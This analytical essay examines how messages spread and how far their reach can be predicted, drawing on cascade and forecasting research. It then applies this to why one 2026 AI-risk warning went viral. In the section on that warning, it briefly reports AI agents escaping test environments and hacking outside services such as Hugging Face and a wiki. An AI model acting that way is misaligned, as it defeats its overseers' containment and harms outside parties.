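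BuzzFeed gave its writers a similar number, called "social lift". The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Kucharski quotes, recalled that a lift of two meant one click from elsewhere for every click through the website, and equated this with an R of 1. The formula gives an R of 0.5, because the total audience is twice the seed audience.

Luck also makes little difference when a message spreads only through ordinary sharers. In the example with 10,000 seeds, about two-thirds of reruns would end within 2,000 of the expected 20,000 people. But if one of the hundred or so people who share the message has a million viewers, that share adds a million people directly and about a million more through further sharing. Whether such a person shares the message can affect the size of the audience more than everything else in the chain.

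### Most hits are broadcasts

In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced who passed things on to whom in seven settings, including links on Twitter, a Facebook app and an online game. In each setting, at least 73% of starting points led to no further adopters. The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 people, including the person who started it, which by the formula gives an R of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Only 1% to 6% of adoptions were more than one step from a starting point. The four largest cascades were also shallow, and in two of them nearly everyone got the link from one user with a very large following.

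Seven settings might have missed the rare epidemics, so Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, looked at about a billion cascades of links to news, videos, images and petitions on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, which left 219,855 to study.

They wanted to distinguish a broadcast, in which many people get something directly from one source, from a chain that runs through many generations. Their measure, structural virality, is the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree of who got it from whom:

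ν = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the number of people, dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between people *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If 100 people all share a post directly from its author, any two of them are two steps apart and ν is 1.98. If the post instead passes from the author through the same 100 people one at a time, ν is 34.

Large cascades took almost every form between these extremes, but broadcasts dominated. Among images and videos, even cascades with 10,000 or more reposts had a median ν below 3. The correlation between size and structural virality was close to zero for images and videos, 0.04 for petitions and 0.2 for news. Petitions spread through longer chains, with a median ν between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because few accounts with huge followings post them. An AI campaign that relies on petitions may therefore depend more on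 chains of ordinary supporters than one that relies on video.

They simulated items spreading through networks of 25 million users, keeping R below 1. When everyone had a similar number of contacts and every item was equally infectious, all cascades ended up about the same size, unlike those on Twitter. When some items were far more infectious than others, cascade sizes had a heavy tail, but the big cascades were long chains, which is also unlike Twitter. The best match came from equally infectious items on a network where a few users had enormous numbers of contacts, though the simulated cascades still varied less in structure than the real ones. Large differences in reach can therefore arise without differences in appeal, provided that some accounts are much larger than others. The simulations don't show that the real items were equally appealing.

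*Innovation adoption* (2021) objects that the measure ignores who started the cascade, so it doesn't distinguish a broadcast by the author from one by a celebrity who found the post later. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) also attributes very large cascades on the Chinese platform Weibo mainly to broadcasts. But the Twitter data come from a time when people mostly saw posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

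### Limited attention

A message also competes with everything else people could read. In *Competition among Memes in a World with Limited Attention*, Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012) simulated users who saw only a short list of recent posts and either wrote something new or reposted an item from the list. All items were equally appealing, yet popularity became about as unequal as on Twitter, as long as the simulated network was structured like Twitter's.

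If a fifth of the posts on a platform are original and the other four-fifths are reposts, each post leads on average to 0.8 reposts (an R of 0.8), however good the posts are. If the number of reposts varies at random around that average, 45% of original posts get none, and about one in 700 starts a chain of 100 or more posts. Making every post more appealing would not change the average unless people reposted more and wrote less. A campaign can still raise its own R, but largely by drawing reposts away from other posts.

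Some of the same researchers concluded in a 2017 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that low-quality information was as likely to go viral as high-quality information. They withdrew that conclusion and retracted the paper in 2019 after finding errors in their analysis. The 2012 simulation does not depend on the retracted paper. It shows that limited attention can make equal items very unequal in popularity, but it gives no reason to think that quality makes no difference on real platforms.

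### Feeds that choose the audience

On a recommendation feed, a message can reach strangers without anyone sharing it. Kucharski gave two talks on a similar topic within a week in 2016, one at the Royal Institution in London and one at Google. Both went up on YouTube channels with similar numbers of subscribers. After a year or so, the Royal Institution talk had over a million views and the Google talk had about 10,000.

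The Royal Institution video got around a hundred views a day for its first few months. Then YouTube put it on the homepage and later listed it beside other popular videos. Almost 90% of its viewers came from these two places, and it has now passed 3.5 million views. Structurally, this is a broadcast with the platform as the source. Comparing two talks gives only anecdotal evidence, and the Royal Institution version may have been better. But a friend-to-friend chain that had slowed to a hundred views a day would have been very unlikely to recover this way.

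Feeds also respond to a post's appeal differently than friends do. Suppose a feed shows each new post to 100 people. If at least 5% of them react, it shows the post to another 1,000, then to 10,000 and finally to 100,000, applying the same condition at each step. These numbers are invented, and real feeds are more complicated because they choose a different audience for each post and compare the post with whatever else is available.

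| | Post that 5.5% of viewers react to | Post that 4.5% of viewers react to |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the first test | 65% | 47% |
| Chance of reaching the last 100,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

If the same two posts spread among friends with R values of 0.55 and 0.45, the better one would get only 22% more viewers. The feed turns that small difference in appeal into a 500-fold difference in the chance of a large audience, because the later tests are big enough to measure appeal accurately. The first test is too small to do this, and it stops the better post a third of the time. In Music Lab, failure was easier to predict than success. A feed like this would produce the opposite pattern, in which the hits are reliably appealing and the flops include many good posts.

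### When appeal wins

Recent models combine social influence, recommendations and quality. In the version by Cocca, Frasca and Ravazzi (2025), in *A Coupled Friedkin-Johnsen Model of Popularity Dynamics in Social Media*, each user updates the attention she gives to each influencer in every round:

new attention = α × (attention from the people who influence her) + β × (the influencer's share of total popularity) + γ × (the influencer's quality)

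The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The β term stands for a platform that recommends whatever is already popular. Quality has a fixed value and attracts attention independently of popularity, so it corresponds to appeal.

In this model, if γ, the weight on quality, is zero, everyone ends up giving any given influencer the same amount of attention. That amount depends on who paid attention to the influencer at the start and how influential those people were. If γ is positive, even if it is very small, the starting point has no effect in the long run and popularity becomes proportional to quality. For example, three influencers with qualities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 end up with 20%, 47% and 33% of the attention.

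That result depends on there being no chance events. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, replaced the smooth updating with random choices, so that each user either engages with a channel in a given round or does not. With no weight on quality, one channel now ends up with all the attention, and any channel that has at least one supporter at the start can be the winner. When every user gives quality some weight, no channel can win for good. But if the weight is small, one channel can dominate for a long time before another replaces it. They simulated 500 users and five channels with qualities from 0.1 to 0.9:

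| Weight on quality (γ) | Weight on other users (α) | Weight on popularity (β) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Channels rank by quality |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Channels of different quality often do equally well, and a weaker one sometimes becomes very popular |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Popularity varies most, and a moderate early lead feeds on itself |

Where early support comes from also matters. In one example with two communities, members of the first give 8% of their social attention to the second, while members of the second give 42% to the first. Before any effect of recommendations, winning over a tenth of the first community raises a channel's chance of eventual dominance about five times as much as winning over a tenth of the second. Ravazzi and colleagues also show that a platform can shorten periods of dominance by giving every channel some exposure regardless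 of its popularity.

*Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?* (2025), which draws on Facebook data, adds that attention fades unless an influencer keeps posting, and that popularity affects how often influencers post. In its model, outside events such as news can also change an influencer's popularity. The model's outcomes are likewise a matter of chance and don't converge on a single state.

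Nobody has measured γ for X, YouTube or TikTok, so a campaign can't use these models to tell which regime it is in. Ravazzi and colleagues compared their model with the weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube between June 2020 and July 2023. Each channel's share of views fluctuated from week to week, but most channels' running averages settled down. This fits the model but is weak evidence, because a three-year running average changes little towards the end, whatever produces the numbers.

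The models also describe channels over thousands of rounds. A post on X has only a few hours to spread, so it is more like a channel in its opening rounds, when chance matters most. A messenger who posts for years gets many more rounds, so their typical reach may be a good guide to their appeal even if the reach of any one warning is not.

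## How much of a message's reach can be known in advance?

Nobody has measured how much weight real platforms give to quality, but forecasting is another way to estimate how much of a message's reach is luck. If reach depends on the message's text, messenger and timing, then enough data on those things should make it predictable. Researchers have used huge sets of past posts, copies of the same content and randomised tests of headlines to test how far reach can be predicted.

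### Forecasts made before posting

In 2011, Eytan Bakshy and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would repost links on Twitter, using features of each link and of the user who posted it. Their best model explained about 34% of the variance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

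| Information available before posting | Share of variance in reposts explained |
|---|---|
| The link's site and subject, the time of posting, and how earlier posts of the link had done | under 5% |
| The poster's followers, activity and account age | close to 20% |
| The same facts about the poster, plus average reposts of their earlier posts | 42% |
| The same, for the 183 million posts with complete data | 48% |

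The poster's past record alone predicted reach almost as well as all the features together. That record mixes the size of someone's audience with their skill at writing posts, so the 42% is not all due to circumstances. Content may also matter more than its low figure suggests, because the features were coarse and none of them measured whether a post was funny or alarming. The posters' followings ranged from a hundred people to the singer Katy Perry's 76 million, and next to differences that large, even a strong effect of content explains little of the variance.

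Martin and colleagues think that much of the unexplained half is luck, because forecasts based on the poster's record hardly improved when they added more features. Bakshy's results also suggested luck, since his model's forecasts were almost exactly right on average but individual posts were scattered widely around them. However, this kind of scatter also appears when posts differ in ways that a model doesn't measure. If a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, a forecast of 50% heads is right on average, even though each coin can land only one way.

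To find out how well a perfect forecaster could do, the team simulated reposting on a network of 7 million accounts. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of starting account and reproduction number (R), 8 billion in all. A forecaster who knows both can be wrong only because of luck, as the rerun test defines it. When every item had the same R, of 0.2 or 0.3 as on Twitter, she could explain 93% of the variance in cascade size from knowing which account had started the cascade. When R averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% from item to item, the most she could explain fell to 60%. This is probably because more infectious items produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more from run to run.

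Luck accounts for 7% of the variance in one simulated world and 40% in the other. Small errors in judging appeal also make reach much harder to predict. With identical items and an R of 0.3, the share of variance explained fell from 80% to below 60% as the forecaster's typical error in estimating R rose from 20% to 30%. The simulation leaves out ranking software and news events, and including them could make luck matter more.

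Newer methods have not greatly improved forecasts made from the post alone. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on discussion threads from Bluesky, a site similar to X, and from three Reddit forums. Given only the opening post and its context, the best model explained 21% of the variance in the final number of posts on Bluesky and 12% to 14% on Reddit, measured on a logarithmic scale. For likes, it explained 50% on Bluesky but only 9% to 26% on Reddit. Follower counts, which the model had only for Bluesky, probably explain much of this gap. General-purpose language models did worse than the specialised model on every Bluesky test, even with extra training or examples of similar past posts.

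### What the first hour adds

Forecasts improve sharply once people have started to share a message. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. They asked whether a photo with *k* reshares would reach 2*k*, because almost all cascades are small and a forecaster who always answered "small" would nearly always be right.

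That question is close to a coin toss. The sizes of the cascades followed a power law with an exponent α of about 2, for which the chance that a photo with *k* reshares reaches *x* is

(*k* / *x*)^(α − 1)

With α = 2, a photo with *k* reshares has a one-half chance of reaching *x* = 2*k*. A photo with five reshares therefore has about one chance in a thousand of doubling ten times, to 5,120.

After a photo had been reshared five times, a model using all the available information was right 79.5% of the time about whether its reshares would double. Accuracy was 78.0% using only the timing of views and reshares, 63.7% using only facts about the original poster, and 55.8% using only the photo and caption. The model was right more than 80% of the time for photos posted by organisations and celebrities, but slightly under 70% for those posted by ordinary users. Forecasts became more accurate as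 reshares accumulated, even though doubling then required more new reshares.

Forecasts like these are useful, but they don't explain why a message succeeds or show how to write another successful one. Martin and colleagues summarise the logic of such forecasts as "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today".

Sahu and colleagues give recent figures for the number of posts in a thread:

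| | Variance explained by the opening post and its context | Variance explained after an early period |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 21% | 55% (20 minutes) |
| Reddit, r/AMA (question-and-answer sessions) | 12% | 62% (1 hour) |
| Reddit, r/Gaming | 13% | 69% (90 minutes) |
| Reddit, r/Futurology | 14% | 75% (3 hours) |

Part of this gain comes from counting posts that had already appeared, which made up between 14% and 27% of the eventual total by the end of these periods. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, set a harder test by forecasting only the reposts still to come. Using data from a Twitter post's first hour, their model forecast reposts over the rest of the first three days with a typical error of a factor of 2.2. If it forecast 1,000 further reposts, the actual number would usually be between about 450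 and 2,200.

Zhu and colleagues collected Weibo posts about trending events. Predictions of their reach were typically off by a factor of 3.2 after half an hour and 2.8 after an hour. Two models that used only the text and images were off by a factor of more than five. The Weibo posts are probably more like AI warnings than the Twitter posts, which got only 32 reposts on average.

### Copies of the same content

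Comparing copies of the same content removes the differences that make forecasts hard to interpret. In *The Untold Story of the Clones*, Borghol, Ardon and colleagues (2013) studied 1,761 copies of 48 videos, each uploaded to YouTube by many people, to find what explained a copy's views six months after upload.

Among copies of 48 videos, the total views of all the uploader's videos explained 41% of the variance in a copy's views. Adding which of the 48 videos the copy showed raised this to 64%. Which video it showed and the uploader's age together explained only 25%, so content alone explained at most a quarter. Both results have weaknesses. The researchers counted each uploader's views when they collected the data, so a successful copy had already added to its uploader's total. People had also thought all 48 videos worth copying, which makes them more alike in appeal than videos in general.

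Uploading early also helped. The most viewed copy was the first upload in 27% of the sets and among the first five in 60%. In a set of about 30 copies, the typical size, chance alone would give 3% and 17%. Differences kept growing, because a copy with ten times the views of another got about ten times as many new views in the following week. YouTube's search was the main reason the two most viewed copies in a set got more views than the rest.

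Cheng and colleagues found the same inequality among 983 Facebook photos that people had uploaded many times, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79 for the spread of copies of one photo. Early uploads again did better, and the largest cascade was about twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last. About half the time, a model that had briefly observed how ten copies were spreading correctly picked the one that would spread most, compared with 10% for a random guess. The copies had different uploaders, so these gaps reflect both luck and differences in audience.

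*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) comes closer to the rerun test. It uses 632,000 pairs of Twitter posts in which a user posted the same text twice, changing only the spacing. When the user had more than 5,000 followers and the posts were less than 12 hours apart, the two repost counts had a correlation of 0.85.

In the simple model of reach, two runs of one message share their appeal and circumstances and differ only in luck, so the correlation between them equals the share of variance that is not due to luck. On that reading, luck accounts for about 15% of the variance. The estimate is rough because the accounts had audiences of very different sizes, which makes luck's share smaller than it would be among posts from one account. For all the other pairs the correlation was only 0.31, but they include long gaps between runs and small accounts, so that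 figure reflects changed conditions as well as luck.

Tan and colleagues mainly studied how wording affects reposts. They compared pairs of tweets in which the same Twitter user posted the same link with different text, which holds the author and the subject fixed. From 1.77 million such pairs, they kept 11,404 in which the wording differed a lot and one version got clearly more reposts. They showed 100 of these pairs to 106 people and asked which version others would be more likely to repost. The average person was right 61% of the time.

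Pooling people's guesses made them more accurate. The majority's answer was right for 73% of the pairs, and for more than 90% of the pairs on which at least four-fifths of people agreed. But people agreed that strongly on fewer than a third of the pairs.

A program trained on pairs of tweets with the same author and topic picked the more reposted version 66% of the time. Another program, trained on the most and least reposted tweets in general, distinguished those two groups with 99% accuracy but picked the more reposted version in only about 55% of the pairs. So popular posts are easy to recognise mostly because of who wrote them and what they are about. Asking for a repost helped, as did longer and more informative text that resembled newspaper headlines. The study used only the pairs with the largest differences in reposts, so the effect of wording in an ordinary pair is probably smaller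 and harder to predict.

Titles matter on Reddit too. In 2013, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 132,000 submissions of 16,700 images that people had posted repeatedly under different titles. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, the titles with more upvotes balanced novelty and familiarity. A title that worked in one community could also fail in another.

The effect of timing is hard to separate from that of age. In *When or What?*, Wu and Liang (2025) sorted 4,475 TED talks from 2006 to 2022 into 14 topics and concluded that a talk's year mattered more than its topic for its view count. But older talks have had longer to collect views, and changes in TED's popularity would produce the same pattern. The order of uploads in Borghol's sets is better evidence, since the copies compared within each set are of the same video.

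### Headlines tested on random readers

Randomised experiments can show what a change of wording does, because similar groups of readers see the different versions at the same time. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy, a website known for its emotional headlines, ran thousands of these tests, showing different readers different headlines or images for the same story. Researchers later released the results as the Upworthy Research Archive.

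In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues used 22,743 of the experiments to study emotional words. Readers saw the stories' roughly 105,000 versions more than 370 million times and clicked on them about 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Positive words lowered the rate.

Negative words have a reliable but small effect on clicks. The average click rate was about 1.5%, so the 2.3% increase from one more negative word adds three or four clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appears. If sharing rose by the same 2.3%, a message with an R of 0.5 would gain about 2% in total audience and one with an R of 0.9 about 26%. This is the average effect of a single word, and whole headlines can differ by much more. The result also concerns appeal, not accuracy or persuasiveness.

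Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about the dangers of AI, says that his video about an experiment on a chatbot failed at first, then reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. This is possible, because if a feed tests each video on larger and larger audiences, a modest rise in the click rate can decide whether the video reaches a large audience. But "blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words, so the Upworthy result gives no reason to expect a large gain from swapping one for the other.

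A single uncontrolled title change is weak evidence of the title's effect because nobody knows how the video would have done under its old title. Some videos take off late without any change, as Kucharski's Royal Institution talk did when YouTube put it on the homepage. Creators are also most likely to change a title when a video is doing unusually badly, and its performance would then probably improve anyway.

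People mostly hear about title changes that were followed by success. Suppose that one failed video in a hundred later takes off whatever its title is, and that 300 creators each change the title of a failed video. About three will see a late success and credit the new title, while the rest will have no success to report. A better test would show the old and new titles to random halves of the audience at the same time, and repeat this for many videos.

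### Can professionals guess what persuades?

Campaigns often rely on experienced staff instead of tests to judge which messages will persuade. In a 2024 study, David Broockman and colleagues measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues in survey experiments and asked 1,524 people who work in politics to predict the results. These practitioners did barely better than chance. Members of the public did about as well, once the researchers corrected for the public's tendency to overestimate how much messages persuade. Practitioners who considered themselves experts on an issue were no better at predicting the effects of messages about it.

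This study tested predictions of persuasion, not reach, and professionals may be better at predicting what will spread because they see view counts every day but rarely learn whether a post changed anyone's mind. Tan's volunteers also did somewhat better than chance at judging what people would repost. Still, a campaign has little reason to expect a warning to convince the public just because its staff find it convincing.

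### Before release, after an hour, and never

None of these studies measured AI warnings, and most counted reposts, replies or likes instead of views, so the estimates below are rough. They apply to warnings from many messengers, and luck's share would be larger among warnings from a single account. The last column assumes that reach has a standard deviation of 1 in log₁₀ views, as in the earlier illustrations.

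| What a forecaster has | Share of variance foreseeable | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone, before release | 5% to 20% | a factor of 8 to 9 |
| The text and the messenger's past reach, before release | 40% to 50% | a factor of 5 to 6 |
| The first hour or so of spread | 55% to 75% | a factor of 3 to 5 |

Probably between 15% and 40% of the variance in a message's reach is impossible to predict before release. The lower figure comes from the identical Twitter posts and the higher one from the simulation with varied items. The rest of what forecasters miss before release comes from appeal and circumstances they have not measured. Forecasts made an hour after release can do better than this limit suggests, because some of the luck has already affected the numbers.

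Very large audiences are the hardest to foresee. If a warning is forecast from its text and messenger to get one million views, with a typical error of a factor of 5.5, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, it has about one chance in eleven of passing ten million views and one in 290 of passing a hundred million. Before release, a forecaster could say that a hundred million views was possible, but given 290 such warnings, she could not say which one would get that many.

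## Why did one AI warning spread so much further than similar ones?

In early September 2026, nobody would have predicted that Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI would pass a hundred million views. He was 27, had worked at Anthropic for four months in a role that wasn't senior, and more famous people had already said much the same thing. Commentators later offered at least half a dozen reasons for his success. Comparing his posts with earlier warnings can rule out some of these reasons as complete explanations, and the order of events in the first two days rules out others.

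### The resignation and the response

Coxon had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives tone down their fears for the press. According to paddo, the sixth post suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. Little of this was news, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing secrets.

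The first post had nearly 76 million views by the next morning, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, which credits the entertainment news site Deadline. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) recorded 100 million on the Wednesday. Axios interviewed Coxon that day and put the count above 115 million in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that it had passed 150 million by Thursday afternoon. On Sunday morning, paddo counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. All these outlets used the same public counter on X, so their figures confirm the pace of growth but don't verify how X counts views.

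Several reports mistakenly counted these views as people. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

More than half of Sunday's total arrived after the first night, which is unusual on X, where most posts fade within hours. Interviews and news coverage probably helped keep the post spreading. Coxon spoke to WIRED, Time and Axios, and gave Anderson Cooper a television interview that Marcus (2026) objected to in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

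Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Some of this was already under way. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence earlier in the month (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He had just published an essay on slowing AI development, in which he wrote that this would not mean halting model training.

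### Four earlier warnings

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with earlier warnings from people in the industry. Four of them make the closest comparisons:

| | Messenger | Claim | Channel | Reach | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, on leaving Google | General AI may come sooner than he had thought; 10% to 20% odds of catastrophe | Interview with The New York Times | No view count | ChatGPT five months old; data centers not a political issue |
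| May 2024 | Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, on resigning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Thread on X | 6.1 million views | Followed a boardroom fight that many saw as an internal matter |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, on resigning | "The world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises | Letter posted on X | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Opinion beginning to turn against data centers |
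| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | Open letter on its own website | No view count | OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Thread on X and an exclusive in The Wall Street Journal | 169 million views in five days | Several more escapes; majorities against local data centers |

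Only three of the five warnings have a view count. The American Bazaar independently reported over a million views for Sharma's post. The figure for Leike's, 6 million, comes from Lichtenberg. paddo gives the same number but may have taken it from Lichtenberg's article, which paddo cites on another point. Hinton's interview spread through newspapers and television, which publish no comparable number, and people kept referring to it for years. The July letter made a technical request. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's account on X shared it, but a view count for that post would miss everyone who read about the letter in the news.

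Commentators assembled this set of cases only after Coxon's warning had spread. That warning also differs from the others in several ways, and with one that spread and two measured ones that did not, any feature unique to Coxon's will appear to explain its reach. The comparison is better at showing that a factor was not enough by itself, because an earlier warning had it and did not spread.

Sharma's resignation may also have made the public more receptive to Coxon's, since a second departure from the same company in a year looks like a trend, as ContentGrip argues. If so, Coxon's 169 million views were partly due to warnings that seemed to have failed.

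### The moment

Coxon told WIRED that his success was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from test environments. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, and in early September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki, according to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the public to damp ground that had dried out. Others had given warnings for years, but Coxon's came when more people outside the industry had begun to think that AI mattered.

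Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Polls by several organisations found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. This could have made people more willing to believe bad things about AI companies. But people in those polls objected to the effects on electricity and land, while Coxon warned about extinction.

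If timing matters, the same kind of warning from the same kind of person should do better in September 2026 than before. The best evidence is Evan Hubinger, the senior Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon. He had issued similar warnings for years, including a 2022 talk in which he guessed that an AI in a position to kill people would do so, but they attracted little attention outside the field. In September he endorsed Coxon's thread and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newton reports that this post got 41 million views, a quarter of Coxon's count at the time. Hubinger and his claim had hardly changed, so the larger audience must have had another cause. However, he was replying to a post that was already spreading, and would probably have got far fewer views a week earlier.

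If timing explains the spread of Coxon's warning, other warnings from the same weeks should also have spread unusually far, but the evidence fits this less well. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of self-improving AI, which Newton thought covered the same themes more mildly. On the day of the resignation, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, gave a stark warning on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast. The July letter also came after the first escape. None of them got a response like the one to Coxon, although nobody has published comparable counts. The summer's events probably increased the likely reach of every such warning, but they can't explain why Coxon's spread so much further than the others.

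### Colleagues who agreed

According to paddo, the thread went viral because people inside the companies confirmed it. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) also credits the public support of two current Anthropic employees, Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior staff tend to worry more. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* covered the three researchers' posts as a single story.

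The theory is plausible because an accusation from someone who has left a company is easy to dismiss, but much harder to dismiss when a senior colleague agrees with it. It also fits the two measured warnings that did not spread widely, since paddo says the companies' staff stayed silent after earlier resignations.

The order of posting helps test whether posts by Hubinger, Marks and Sanders caused Coxon's warning to spread. Each post's ID number on X encodes the time it was posted, and the IDs in the links given by Newton and paddo show that Hubinger posted 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. That was early enough to have affected most of the first night's 76 million views. Marks posted about six hours after Coxon and Sanders about fifteen, too late to explain the start, though they may have prolonged the spread. An hourly record of Coxon's views would show whether growth sped up after Hubinger's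 post, but nobody has published one.

The July letter is the strongest evidence that staff confirmation doesn't fully explain why Coxon's warning spread so far. Its signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and were far more numerous and senior than the people who endorsed Coxon. However, they asked for tools to slow AI development and did not publicly give a number for the risk of extinction. Confirmation may therefore work only when insiders confirm something frightening, in which case the content of the claim mattered too.

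Seniority does not explain the pattern either. Hinton, Leike and Sharma all had more standing than Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, not safer. Any advantage he had as a messenger came from his recent access to both companies, or perhaps arose because nobody expected him to complain.

### Equity and the exclusive

Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up money suggests sincerity, and ContentGrip argues that it made his motives harder to attack. But Axios reported the forfeited equity as a scoop on Wednesday, when the post already had over 115 million views. If most people first learned of it then, it can't explain the first two-thirds of his audience. At most, it helped keep the post spreading and made viewers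 more likely to believe him.

Sceptics cited by paddo found that The Wall Street Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety groups of his plan and asked them to amplify the thread, which he considers normal practice.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further and describes the resignation as part of a strategy by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good through careful measurement and has long funded work on AI risk. His evidence is that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, in 2021, and reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation close to the movement in 2022. Both came before his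 jobs at AI companies. Goertzel concedes that the exact amount is gossip, since the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

Even if Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, that background does little to explain why the warning spread so far. The same network had good reason to promote earlier warnings but could not make them spread as widely. The newsletter Obsolete similarly argues that if a campaign could buy 100 million views on X in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. A group allied with the industry's political fund has offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video.

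This is a good argument that coordination alone was not enough, but a weaker argument that it did not help. Early donations helped projects in the Kickstarter trials, and early shares by accounts with many followers may have helped Coxon's posts in the same way. Leike and Sharma may have had help that nobody investigated, because people mostly look for hidden organisation behind successes. Hinton also had newspaper coverage. So the comparison suggests that Coxon's preparations made a large audience more likely, but it doesn't show by how much.

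### The words

The quoted parts of Leike's and Coxon's posts differ a good deal, though Lichtenberg calls the posts "nearly identical". Leike complained about his company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, gave a date and described what executives admit in private. Sharma's letter mentioned AI as one of several connected crises, and Gizmodo reported that he had a deep concern for "something". Given their appeal alone, it is not surprising how the three ranked in reach. Lambert thinks fear was crucial, because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it.

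Frightening words alone don't explain why Coxon's post spread so far, because Hinton's odds of catastrophe and Hubinger's 2022 talk did not spread in the same way. The post wasn't specific either, and Forlini criticises it for offering no proof, no examples and nothing that regulators could act on. Changes in wording also had modest effects in the Upworthy tests, although a recommendation feed can magnify them.

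Coxon's post had about one repost for every 1,030 views. Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts and one million views after two days, or one repost for every 200 views. This rough comparison suggests that Coxon's wording did not make each viewer more eager to share the post than Sharma's did, since his repost rate was about a fifth of hers.

The 169-fold gap in views between the two posts can then be divided into two factors:

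169 ≈ 33 (times as many reposts) × 5 (times as many views per repost)

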